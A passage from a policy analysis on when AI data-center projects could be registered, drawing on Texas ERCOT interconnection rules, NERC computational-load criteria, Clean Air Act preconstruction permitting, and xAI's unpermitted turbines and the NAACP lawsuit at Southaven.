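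The difference matters for a campus built in small steps, such as the ten connected 20-megawatt halls used earlier to compare the reporting bills.

| How the owner asks for power | Request that first triggers disclosure | Later requests that trigger nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW at once | The only one | None |
| 20 MW at a time | The fourth, which brings the total to 80 MW | Six |
| 80 MW, then 60 MW twice | The first | Two |

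In the last two rows, the owner adds 120 megawatts after the state's only review of the campus. The commission could prevent this by counting growth from the last total that ERCOT studied, so that the second 60-megawatt request would count as 120. The House version partly addresses the problem by charging a further study fee to a customer that asks for more capacity after the first screening.

### How many requests lead to a data center

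By June 2026, ERCOT was tracking more than 438,000 megawatts of requests from large customers, nearly 89 percent of it for data centers, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). The requests total 5.1 times the highest demand ever recorded on ERCOT's grid, which was 85,508 megawatts in August 2023.

Texas is unlikely to build all of this. *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) reports that ERCOT's forecasts imply the state must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, and that ERCOT itself considers those forecasts wrong because of the influx of data centers. Three comparisons give a rough idea of how much will be built.

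- If large customers alone doubled the state's record demand, they would use about a fifth of the requested megawatts.
- The Houston utility CenterPoint expects its load to grow 50 percent by the end of 2029, according to Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*. The same growth across the state would add about 43,000 megawatts, or a tenth of the requests.
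- Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, gives 37,675 megawatts as the new data-center load that NERC's figures show by the end of 2027. The data-center requests in Texas alone are about ten times that.

These comparisons are imperfect because some of the requested projects would open after 2029 and CenterPoint's growth includes customers other than data centers. Still, a fifth looks like a generous estimate of the share of requested megawatts that will be running by 2030, and a tenth looks plausible. At those rates, an official who registered projects when power was requested would have recorded five to ten megawatts for each one likely to be running by then. SynMax's count of announced projects gave a lower ratio, about three to one, which is unsurprising because those projects were scheduled to open within the year.

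A list with too many projects is easy to keep, but its total would overstate the coming computing capacity by the same factor. It would also be hard to pick out the real projects to visit.

### Whether deposits thin the list

In principle, the Texas deposit separates builders from speculators well. The security and the non-refundable fee total $100 million per gigawatt. That is less than half of 1 percent of the cost of a gigawatt-scale AI campus at Epoch AI's rate, so it would hardly deter a company that means to build. A land developer hoping to find a tenant later would have to post $5 million in security alone for a 100-megawatt request, and would lose at least $4 million of it if no tenant appeared. If every project in the June queue had posted security at the draft's rate, the total would have been about $21.9 billion.

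Rich companies could still afford duplicate requests. A company that asked for the same gigawatt in five places would post $250 million and forfeit between $160 million and $200 million when it dropped four of them, as long as the utilities' costs stayed within the security. Some companies might think that a fair price for a choice of sites. The duty to disclose similar requests is probably more effective against them than the financial security.

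The evidence so far does not show how well deposits work. The commission first proposed the $50,000 security only three months before the 438,000-megawatt count, and customers would post it before the study, not when they join the queue. The queue therefore mostly shows how much power customers request when a request costs little. A flat $100,000 study fee, the minimum in the House version, is $100 per megawatt for a one-gigawatt project.

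The batch process, which the commission approved on June 18, 2026, will provide a better test. ERCOT had been reviewing projects one at a time, which officials called "lengthy and repetitive," Utility Dive reported. It will now study projects of 75 megawatts or more in groups, starting with Batch Zero, and projects must meet maturity and commitment requirements to be included. CenterPoint told investors in July that about 14,000 megawatts in its area would probably qualify. That is a sixth of the state's record demand from one utility's customers, so even the filtered list may include more than gets built.

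Texas has since asked for information as well as money. According to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-center request in the queue. He also warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. The order suggests that the existing files did not reliably identify who was behind each project. Texas officials can also use early notice because the state can refuse a connection.

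A register could list projects when their owners pay the deposit instead of when they request power. It would then include only projects whose owners had committed money, and any that missed the draft's 30-day limit for signing a connection agreement could be removed.

### How much notice the Texas process gives

Grid rules give long notice of projects that need new transmission lines. ERCOT planned to tell Batch Zero applicants in August 2026 how it had classified them, and it expects to finish the transmission plan in fall 2027. By then, a customer waiting for the plan will have had its power schedule on file for more than a year. The Commerce Department's six-month look-ahead would have given at most 184 days' notice.

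The rules are weakest for companies that build quickly. ERCOT expects to open applications for the next group, Batch 1, in summer 2027, and a company that decides on a campus in autumn 2026 may not want to wait. It could generate its own power, as xAI did in part at its first Memphis site. Projects with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, although the commission may still require them to register.

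### NERC's proposal and where it stands

NERC is concerned about data centers that suddenly stop drawing power. In July 2024, a fault on one transmission line led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts at once, most of which did not return for hours, according to the law firm Steptoe. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) reports a drop of roughly 3,800 megawatts in the area of the utility Dominion after another fault on July 22, 2026. A site that draws no power yet cannot cause this, so NERC can use a later trigger than Texas, whose planners have to arrange power lines in advance.

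Henry and Quigley (2026) point out in *Texas RE Update* that federal rules already require every "user, owner and operator" of the high-voltage grid to register with NERC. In practice the duty has fallen on companies that own or run power plants and lines, because NERC's criteria did not cover customers as such. The new criteria would add data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which NERC calls computational loads.

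| | April 2026 draft | August 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 MW of connected load, at least 1 MW of it computing equipment | 50 MW of total connected load |
| Voltage of the connection | At least 60 kilovolts | At least 100 kilovolts |
| Points of connection | A single one | One or more |
| Type of site | Any with that much computing equipment | Mainly computing |

NERC (2026) published the revision on August 19 in response to comments on the April draft, and took further comments until September 18. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, had already ordered it on July 16 to file both the registration criteria and a first set of standards for these sites by December 31 (FERC, 2026).

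The standards, which would set requirements for registered companies, passed their final ballot in October and went to NERC's board (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The 50-megawatt and 100-kilovolt limits were still in place then (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman of CenterPoint estimated in August that FERC would approve the package in the first quarter of 2027.

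### Connected load and the date of registration

Under the August wording, a campus planned for 500 megawatts would not have to register until 50 megawatts were connected. The ten-hall campus would have to register when its third hall brought the total to 60 megawatts, whether the owner had requested power once or ten times. Under the April draft, it would have had to register when its first hall was connected.

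"Connected" is still open to interpretation. Engineers often use "connected load" to mean the combined rating of all the equipment wired in, running or not, so a hall would count once its racks and cooling units are attached. An owner could argue instead for using the highest demand the site has actually drawn, which would delay registration. NERC could avoid the dispute by tying the date to a specific document, such as the utility's approval to energize a given number of megawatts.

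The August text does fix a more serious problem in the April draft, which counted load "at a single point of interconnection." An owner could have kept each counted load small by giving every hall its own feed. The August text adds up the load of all the buildings at one location, across all their points of connection.

The criteria describe a condition and set no deadline that runs from an event such as a permit application. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), registration will begin only after FERC has approved the criteria. NERC will identify the companies that affect reliability and notify them, and its regional organizations will do the daily work. A company that has never dealt with NERC might therefore get no advance notice and learn of its duty from a letter after its site has passed 50 megawatts.

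Grid planners would learn about a project sooner. One of the draft standards would require them to study every new computational load when a connection is requested, and would require the data center's owner to cooperate. A developer with nothing connected would not yet meet the registration criteria, so NERC might be unable to make it cooperate during the study. The utility could still refuse to complete the connection without the data. The planners would then have the early information before the developer appeared in NERC's registry.

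A Texas site of between 50 and 75 megawatts would be too small for the state's disclosure requirement but large enough for NERC's list, where it would appear only after it had power.

### Growth after registration

A registered campus would not register again for each new hall. Under the August draft of the standards, as Meier describes it, the owner would update its technical data at least every 13 months. It would also have to report after finishing a new site, so that the file matched what it had built, and whenever it made a "qualified change."

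The 13-month interval alone would be too long for a campus that grows as fast as Colossus 2 or Abilene, so the rule's effectiveness there depends on what counts as a qualified change. The draft leaves that definition to each regional planning authority, which must publish it. One authority could set the limit at 20 additional megawatts and another at 200. Planners would study a qualified change before it happened, so a low limit would give notice of each phase, even though the original registration gave none.

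A site that passes the registration threshold gradually is harder to catch. An owner with 45 megawatts connected would have no NERC file to update, and could cross the threshold by adding 10 more without a new building or a new feed. The local utility would probably notice first. At a shared campus such as Abilene, the companies could also disagree about who should track the total load, since NERC would register both the company that "owns and maintains" the site and the one that operates it.

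### Objections from developers and utilities

Developers' complaints about the Texas draft mostly concern money. Greenberg Traurig lists the non-refundable fee, the loss of about 80 percent of the security after a withdrawal and the penalties for delay. The delay penalties are the most relevant to timing, because a developer can miss a date when a transformer arrives late, and the rule would charge it much as it would charge a speculator. The six-month grace period partly addresses this problem. In March, the commissioners replied that the rule was only a draft and that companies should send comments. The broader argument for the charges is that without them, ordinary customers could end up paying for lines to projects that never open.

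Utilities object to a different part of the same rule. A Texas utility earns a return on its rate base, the value of what it has invested in the grid. The draft would reduce that base by the connection fees and forfeited security the utility collects, so the utility would earn less. The complaint matters to a register only indirectly, but a rule that relies on utilities to collect early notices works better if they don't lose money by it.

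Steptoe warned that NERC's April draft would expose data centers to fines and to operational demands far beyond their existing obligations. It calculated that a company whose violation caused an event like the one in July 2024 could owe $17.5 million under FERC's penalty guidelines, although a good compliance program could cut that by half or more. The August revision addresses part of this by raising the threshold and leaving out small sites. The standards also reuse existing language where possible, and NERC plans to change two older standards so that one lapse doesn't count as two violations. NERC did not raise the threshold to the 75 megawatts that Texas uses because, by Brinckman's figures, that limit would cover 80 percent of the data-center load expected by the end of 2027, while a 50-megawatt limit would cover 86 percent.

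The first standards mostly avoid the question of how to treat existing sites fairly. A later standard on how data centers must behave during grid faults could set separate start dates for sites that are already running or have a signed connection agreement. Developers might then hurry to sign before the cutoff. In Texas, however, they have a reason to delay, because signing commits them to a nonrefundable fee.

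## The Clean Air Act: a permit before construction begins

A data center company usually needs an air permit if it burns its own gas to avoid the wait for grid power, or if it takes grid power and keeps diesel generators for blackouts. Under the Clean Air Act, the owner of a large new source of air pollution must get a permit before building it. Congress created this program, called New Source Review, in 1977. It is the main American model of review before construction, and the EPA is still revising its definition of when construction begins.

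### Who needs a permit

In areas where the air meets national standards, a new source is "major" if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons if it belongs to a listed industry such as oil refineries or steam power plants. Data centers are not on the list in eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the federal regulation that sets these thresholds, so 250 tons normally applies to them. In areas with dirtier air, the threshold is 100 tons or less, and the owner must meet a stricter standard for pollution controls.

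Under the regulation, a site's emissions are what its equipment could emit at full capacity, but a legally binding cap on running hours counts as part of the design. The owner of a data center with many diesel generators can therefore stay below the threshold by agreeing to run each one only a few hours a year. The owner then needs only a minor-source permit, which usually comes from the state and has fewer federal requirements.

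An application for a major-source permit must include the source's design capacity, drawings of the plant layout and a detailed construction schedule. It also generally needs a year of air-quality measurements, although the permitting authority can accept as few as four months. Unless suitable measurements already exist, the owner has to choose a site well before applying. An authority that received a copy of the application would learn the location, the on-site power and the building dates, but nothing about the chips.

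### "Commence" and "begin actual construction"

The regulation uses two similar terms for different purposes. An owner has *commenced* construction once it holds every necessary air permit and has either started a continuous building program on the site or signed construction contracts that it cannot cancel "without substantial loss." Officials use this term to decide whether a permit has lapsed.

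An owner who *begins actual construction* without a permit breaks the law. The regulation generally defines this term as "initiation of physical on-site construction activities on an emissions unit" that are permanent. Examples include laying foundations or underground pipework and building permanent storage structures. An emissions unit is any part of the source that emits or could emit pollution, such as a generator.

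Since December 1978 the EPA has let owners plan, order equipment, clear and grade land, and store equipment on the site before that point, all at their own risk. A developer without a permit can sign a contract for fifty generators but can't pour the foundations for them.

Other kinds of work have been harder to classify. The EPA has not always interpreted the rule the same way, according to *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The cases below come from the EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), its latest proposal to change the definition.

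| Year | Work before the permit | EPA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A building for steam boilers, which were exempt, and diesel engines, which were not | Yes, but without the footings, drains or piping for the diesels |
| 1978 | A wastewater plant that nobody would build without its incinerator | No work on any part |
| 1981 | Demolition for a General Motors project in Detroit | Yes |
| 1993 | A retaining wall and excavation at a Georgia-Pacific site | No |
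| 1995 | Footings in cold-weather states | No |
| 2025 | The core and shell of a TSMC chip factory in Arizona | Yes, if the county agrees |

The boiler house and the wastewater plant suggest opposite answers for a data center. Servers emit nothing, so a developer could compare the server hall to the boiler house and build the hall first, leaving out the pads and fuel lines for the generators. But if the developer would never have built the hall without backup power, the wastewater plant is the closer match, and all work would have to wait for the permit. A 1986 memo took the stricter view, counting anything needed to accommodate an emissions unit as part of that unit. In its 2025 letter about TSMC, the EPA called that reading too broad.

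### Phases and the 18-month limits

Regulators have dealt with phased projects since the program's early years. EPA's *Commence Construction*, an index of past guidance, lists memos from 1979 and 1980 on permits for projects built in several phases. A 1978 memo discusses whether officials could wait until just before construction to specify pollution controls for oil-field steam generators, because much better technology seemed close. A developer that registers a campus years ahead has a similar problem, since better chips may be available by the time it builds.

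The current regulation requires officials to review the choice of pollution controls again for each independent phase. They must do this at the "latest reasonable time" that is at least 18 months before construction of the phase commences, and they can ask the owner to show that the earlier choice is still adequate. This timing lets the review reflect current technology while the design can still be changed.

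Under a separate provision, approval lapses if the owner does not commence construction within 18 months of receiving it, stops work for 18 months or more, or fails to finish within a reasonable time. The authority can extend the 18 months if the owner justifies the delay. The gap between approved phases doesn't count as a stoppage, but each phase must commence construction "within 18 months of the projected and approved commencement ..."

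Suppose a state approves a two-phase gas plant for a data center on March 1, 2027. The owner starts the first phase that day and finishes it a year later. The approved start date for the second phase is November 1, 2029.

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Mar 1, 2027 | Permit issued; phase 1 starts |
| Mar 1, 2028 | Phase 1 finished |
| May 1, 2028 | Last day for officials to review the controls for phase 2 |
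| Sep 1, 2028 | Permit would have lapsed if phase 1 had not started |
| Sep 1, 2029 | Permit would lapse if the gap between phases counted as a stoppage |
| Nov 1, 2029 | Approved start of phase 2 |
| May 1, 2031 | Approval for phase 2 lapses if construction has not started |

Without the exception for phases, the owner would lose the permit two months before the second phase was due to start, but with it the owner could start that phase as late as May 2031, 50 months after receiving the permit. The review of the phase's controls might be three years old by then. Officials would have a good argument for repeating it, since the "latest reasonable time" would have moved too.

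These periods suit a power plant better than an AI campus. Crusoe announced the second phase at Abilene less than ten months after it started clearing land for the first. A review 18 months before the second phase would have taken place before any work on the site began.

### The May 2026 proposal

On May 13, 2026, the EPA proposed letting owners build more before they have a permit. The ban on beginning actual construction would cover only physical work on "pollutant-emitting activities," meaning equipment or components in a process that emits or could emit pollution.

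Under the new definition, an owner could excavate, drive piles, pave, pour concrete pads and foundations, and bring in power and water lines. The owner could also put up walls and roofs, as long as they were not closed in on the inside and had no ducts, wiring or anchor bolts designed specifically for polluting equipment. Perkins Coie's *Accelerating AI Infrastructure*, a note for developers, points out that installing backup generators would still require a permit.

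The proposal is less clear about how much of the data hall could be built before the permit is issued. Its list of exempt equipment includes air conditioning for people but does not mention cooling for servers. But the list is not exhaustive, and servers emit nothing, so a developer could argue that it may finish the hall and install the chips while the generator permit is pending. The EPA would leave state and local officials to decide such questions case by case.

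The EPA justifies the change mainly by arguing that the Clean Air Act requires a permit to build something that emits pollution, and that a plain concrete pad emits none. It presents this as the best reading of the act because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of a law merely because the law is ambiguous. The agency also cites long delays, inconsistent past answers and the difficulty of scheduling outdoor work around winter. EPA (2026) said in its press release that the change would support data centers and the power plants that supply them.

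Industry groups had asked for something similar for decades. In 2017 comments that the EPA quotes, the oil company BP said applicants would risk wasting money on foundations to avoid losing a construction season. The American Petroleum Institute wanted to allow all work short of installing the polluting equipment. The law firm Gibson Dunn predicts in *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026) that the effect on data-center developers could be substantial, because they could pour foundations, run electrical wiring and install piping while they waited for a permit. The Data Center Coalition supports faster permitting and says it is compatible with strong environmental safeguards, according to Harder's *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026).

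Comments closed on June 29. *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) reported that in mid-October the EPA's actions on data centers were still a mix of guidance in effect and proposals that were not final. The agency appears not to have issued a final rule on construction by early December, so the 1980 definition still applies, although the EPA now reads it more loosely and lets local officials do the same.

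A final rule would apply immediately where the EPA issues the permits itself and in most states that use the federal regulation directly. States with their own approved programs could have up to three years to change their rules, and they could keep stricter ones. The EPA has asked whether to require those states to change their rules at all.

The proposed rule would delay notice to a register triggered by the air permit application. On the four-hall timeline, the developer applies in month 8, before breaking ground. If it could break ground first, it might apply in month 14, four months before installing the generators. The lead time would then fall from 610 days to about 430 at 16-bit precision, and from 520 to about 330 at 8-bit.

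### The argument from money already spent

The EPA itself has made the main practical argument against its proposal. In 1978 it warned that officials would find it "extremely difficult" to refuse a permit if the refusal left part of a project standing idle. In 1996 it argued that companies that put "equity in the ground" before getting a permit could weaken officials' freedom to decide and citizens' ability to challenge the decision.

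Environmental groups now make the same case. According to the NRDC Action Fund's campaign page *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, the pressure to approve a permit becomes "overwhelming" once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a half-finished facility.

The EPA replies that the Clean Air Act doesn't mention this concern, and that after nearly 50 years of experience, officials no longer need the protection. Owners would build at their own risk. Officials choosing the required pollution controls could not count the cost of altering what the owner had already built. The agency has also asked whether it should explicitly forbid officials from considering an applicant's losses.

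That ban would help if a dispute reached court, but it would do less to protect an official whose governor wants the campus to open. A refusal could also put $1.2 billion at risk if the developer of a one-gigawatt site had spent even a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for buildings, land and utility works before the permit decision. The environmental groups seem to be right on this point, although their legal case does not depend on it.

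NRDC's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026), which eleven organizations signed, focuses on what the act means by a source. The act bars building a "major emitting facility" without a permit, and its examples of such facilities are whole plants, such as refineries and steel mills. The groups point out that when Congress meant part of a plant, it used narrower terms elsewhere in the act, such as "emissions units." They consider even the existing definition too lenient.

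They also object that the review covers more than emissions. In areas with dirty air, officials must compare alternative sites and sizes before issuing a permit. That comparison would have little value if the owner had already poured foundations at its preferred site. This may be the hardest objection for the EPA to answer, because keeping the same emissions limits would not restore the choice of site. The EPA acknowledges that no federal court has yet decided which kinds of construction require a permit.

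### Public notice for smaller sources

On July 7, 2026, the EPA published another proposal, which would let states decide whether to announce certain minor-source permit applications and take public comments for 30 days before approving them. Federal rules now require both steps. *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reported that the agency had received more than 4,200 comments by the August 21 deadline and had not made the rule final by October 6. The EPA appears not to have done so since. The EPA says the change would empower states, and environmentalists say it would silence communities, according to *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits* (Chemnick, 2026).

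The change could matter for data centers because companies have good reason to stay below the major-source threshold. Harder describes a permit for the developer VoltaGrid that limits nitrogen oxides to 49.97 tons a year in an area of Texas where the threshold is 50. In July, three environmental groups gave notice that they intended to sue VoltaGrid and another company, Vantage, alleging that companies divide or limit projects to qualify for the easier permit. A cap just under the threshold is not illegal in itself. Neither company responded to Harder's questions.

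Under the July proposal, a state would still receive every application, so the rules for a register could require the state to forward a copy. The public would lose more access to information, because residents could hear of a project only after its approval, and researchers who estimate the size of data centers from permit files might get those files later or miss them.

### Which reasons for early review apply to a register

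Air officials review projects early partly because pollution controls cost less to include in a design than to add afterward. According to testimony before Congress in 1977, building sulfur scrubbers into a new plant cost 25 percent less than adding them later. This reason for early review doesn't apply to a register that only lists facilities, since owners don't have to install anything. It would apply if a later law required something physical, such as power meters that inspectors could read, because an owner with advance notice could allow for them before finishing the interior.

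Permit review also has to come early because officials can refuse the permit, and they would feel pressure to approve a project if refusal left a half-built campus idle. Officials who only register projects don't face that pressure. For them, spending is useful evidence, because a developer that has paid for foundations will probably finish the building. Registering projects only after real spending would exclude most of the Texas power requests that are unlikely to lead to a data center.

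This reasoning fails if the register exists partly to alert another agency that can refuse a permit. That agency would then need the notice before the developer had spent much money, for the reason the EPA gave in 1978.

The regulation requires much less notice when officials have little left to decide. An owner that already has a permit for a portable source can move it to a new site on 10 days' notice if its emissions there will be temporary and within the permit's limits, and if the source stays away from protected or already polluted areas.

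Needing a permit to build also gives a developer a strong reason to apply early, since any delay in applying can hold up the work. A developer who only has to register loses nothing by waiting until the deadline. Lawmakers could create some of the same incentive by requiring a registration number on the air permit application. Developers still couldn't be refused registration, but they couldn't get the permit without it.

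### Definitions and phase rules a register could borrow

The broadest term in the air regulation, "construction", is probably the most useful for a register. It means any physical change, or change in the method of operation, that would change emissions, so installing a generator in an old factory counts even without a new building. A register could define construction as any physical change that would raise a site's computing capacity. This would have covered the fitting-out of the Electrolux factory for Colossus 1, which a duty tied to new buildings might have missed. It would also cover replacing old chips with faster ones.

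"Begin actual construction" would be a poor trigger for a register, because the EPA has spent 48 years explaining which walls, footings and holes the phrase covers. The narrower version proposed in May would be worse. By the same logic, the duty to register would begin when the owner installed the equipment that matters, in this case the racks of chips. At both Colossus 1 and Abilene's first building, that would have given less than three months' notice at 8-bit precision, much less than the first site work would have given.

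The contract test in the Act's definition of "commence" would work better, without the condition that the owner already hold its permits. A duty to register could begin when a company signs a lease, building contract or chip order that it cannot cancel without substantial loss. Such a contract has a date, unlike the "plan" in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The $3.4 billion venture that paid for Abilene's first two buildings was announced in October 2024, 275 to 292 days before the first building crossed the yardstick at 8-bit precision. If the venture included a binding commitment to build, the duty would have begun by the time of that announcement. Companies could try to delay the duty by writing cheap exit clauses into their contracts, so a register would also need a fallback, such as the start of site work.

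A register could also adopt the rule that each phase has its own approved start date, but with a limit shorter than 18 months. The owner would list every phase with an expected date, confirm the chips and their user before each one, and explain any delay of more than, say, six months. If the owner gave no explanation, the authority would mark the phase as inactive. These requirements would have revealed most of the changes at Abilene, including the halved chip count and the new tenant for the expansion. They would also have removed abandoned projects from the active list without a separate cancellation notice.

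Lawmakers could also borrow the Clean Air Act's rule for understated plans. If a source avoided major review only by accepting an emissions limit, and officials later relax that limit, the full requirements apply as though construction had not begun. An AI developer might declare 8 × 10^19 op/s for a campus, stay off the register, and later decide to double that capacity. Under an equivalent rule, the developer would have to file a complete entry for the whole campus, including the halls already built, before adding any chips.

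The air regulation includes a duty that is much like registration. It applies to certain changes at existing steam power plants when the owner projects that emissions will rise by at least half the amount that could require a major permit. Before beginning actual construction, the owner must send the EPA a description of the project and its emissions calculations, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. The owner must then report emissions every year for five years, or for ten if the project increases the unit's capacity. A register could include a similar duty for data centers that are planned to reach half its threshold, so that the authority would already have a file on a site before an addition took it over the threshold.

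## xAI's gas turbines: equipment running before its permit

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction, but xAI has twice run gas turbines for its data centers without one. It began installing the first set in Memphis in the summer of 2024 for Colossus 1. The second set, which supplies Colossus 2, has been in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles away, since August 2025. Regulators in both places accepted that the turbines were temporary and needed no permit. In October 2026, a federal judge rejected part of that reasoning.

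### Memphis

Most of the Memphis dates come from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent the plants' opponents. By its account, xAI started installing turbines shortly after the June 5, 2024 announcement, and residents were the first outsiders to notice. On August 1, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, for any permits covering the site, and the department had none.

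xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock. SELC counted 35 in aerial photographs taken on April 9. Mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 of them were running, so SELC had the site photographed again on April 24 with a thermal camera, which picks up hot exhaust. More than 30 were running.

On June 17 SELC gave xAI 60 days' notice of a lawsuit on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organization. xAI then removed its unpermitted turbines, and on July 2 the department approved the permit for 15 turbines.

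The department also defended the year of operation without a permit. *Primary documents*, an anonymous online collection of the case papers, quotes a letter in which it told SELC that temporary turbines of any size are "nonroad engines" and so fall outside the permit rules for stationary sources. It added that temporary activities need no permit if they do not amount to "beginning actual construction." This second argument has some basis in the federal definition, which covers only permanent work. Oddly, though, it would allow a company to run 35 turbines for a year without a permit but require one to pour the foundation for a single permanent generator.

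SELC appealed on July 16, arguing that under this policy xAI could add turbines at any time without telling the public. The local air pollution board heard the case on December 15, 2025. Several members voiced serious concerns during the seven-hour hearing, but the board dismissed the appeals as moot, presumably because the unpermitted turbines were gone by then and the other 15 had a permit. Nearly 16 months after first writing to the department in August 2024, SELC still had no ruling on whether the exemption was lawful.

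### Southaven: from 3 turbines to 69

MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven on the same day that SELC filed the Memphis appeal. Emails attached to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) show that on July 25 an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to build "energy resources" there using combustion turbines. The department replied on July 29, and three turbines were on site by August 1, 16 days after the purchase.

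The department had told xAI that it needed no permit because the turbines were mobile (each sat on a trailer) and temporary (each would run for less than 12 months). The exemption was "contingent" on both conditions, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

xAI's consultant kept the department informed by email. In mid-August the plan was for 16 turbines, and by September 10 it was for 18. On December 11 the consultant gave a week's notice of nine more, which brought the total to 27, able to generate at least 495 megawatts.

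| Date | Temporary turbines | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 1, 2025 | 3 | Consultant's emails to the state |
| Oct 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
| Jan 3, 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | The state department |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| Mid-July 2026 | 59 | The regulator's emails |
| Jul 30, 2026 | 69 | xAI's agreement with the state |

State officials therefore knew about the first turbines before they arrived, but the public did not. SELC dates the first public sign to November 2025, when neighbors complained about noise. The public learned of the later growth piecemeal too. Gizmodo reported that 19 turbines had arrived between late March and early May 2026, citing emails that SELC had obtained and shared with WIRED. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) cites court filings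 for the figure of 57, and Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) cites the regulator's emails for the figure of 59.

The EPA addressed the legal question on January 9, 2026, while revising its emission standards for new turbines. In a passage quoted by the NAACP, the agency wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, "even those that may be portable," as stationary sources. Five days later xAI applied to Mississippi for a permit to run 41 turbines at Southaven. Hundreds of residents attended the hearing on February 17, and nobody spoke in favor. The state issued the permit on March 10, 55 days after the application. SELC appealed in April, arguing that the state had relied on faulty pollution data.

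The number of temporary turbines more than doubled after the permit. The first of them reached their 12-month limit on August 1, 2026. Two days earlier, the state issued an order that let 13 of the turbines run longer, three by up to five months. xAI agreed to remove all 69 (Nguyen 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*), which it estimated would take a year (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). It had shut down 11 by the end of August (Bennett 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

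If the removal takes a year, Southaven will have had temporary turbines for about two years. The state set its 12-month limit for each turbine, and turbines that arrive in stages also reach the limit in stages, so it did little to restrict how long the plant as a whole could operate.

### The arguments in the lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue over violations. For most claims, they must first give 60 days' notice, and they can't go ahead if the government is already diligently pursuing its own case. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026 and sued 60 days later, on April 14. According to SELC, xAI added six large turbines in March, during the notice period.

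The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250 tons at which a new source needs a major permit. It mainly argues that "mobile sources" are things like cars, trains and construction machines, which pollute as they move. Under federal emission standards, a turbine is stationary if it isn't meant to be propelled while it works, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability." The Southaven turbines stand on concrete pads with fixed gas lines and transformers, and some have exhaust stacks about three stories high. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's summary of the plaintiffs' case.

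The NAACP argues that it doesn't matter whether the turbines were temporary, because Mississippi's rules list 15 kinds of equipment that need no permit and none of these exclusions depends on how long the equipment stays. It also claims that the state agency has no authority to exempt a source that federal law covers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026).

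xAI answered in June that the trailer-mounted turbines were mobile and that it had relied on the state's written view that they needed no permit. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue under the act, and that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law.

On June 15, the Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The motion concerned who may enforce the act and did not address whether the turbines were exempt. The act lets the government join a citizen suit at any time, and the department argued that this includes a right to dismiss the suit, since any penalties would go to the US Treasury and the Constitution gives the executive the power to enforce federal law. It also warned that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports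 military operations. xAI later told an appeals court that the military was using its Grok model for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

The EPA's administrator joined the motion in July, correcting an apparent mistake in the original filing (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*). The EPA had written in January that it treats portable turbines as stationary sources, but it was now backing an end to a suit based on the same view. The two positions are legally compatible, since an agency can think that a company broke a rule and still choose not to pursue it.

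### What the court has decided

On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown held that the EPA administrator could join the case but had no power under the act to dismiss it over the plaintiffs' objection, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government had already appealed in September, treating her delay in ruling on its motion as a refusal. She called that appeal premature, and the appeals court declined to pause the case.

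On October 30 she denied xAI's own motion. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) gives her three grounds: the plaintiffs have a right to sue under the act, the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, and citizen suits don't violate the Constitution. Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that she found the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this position did not bind the court.

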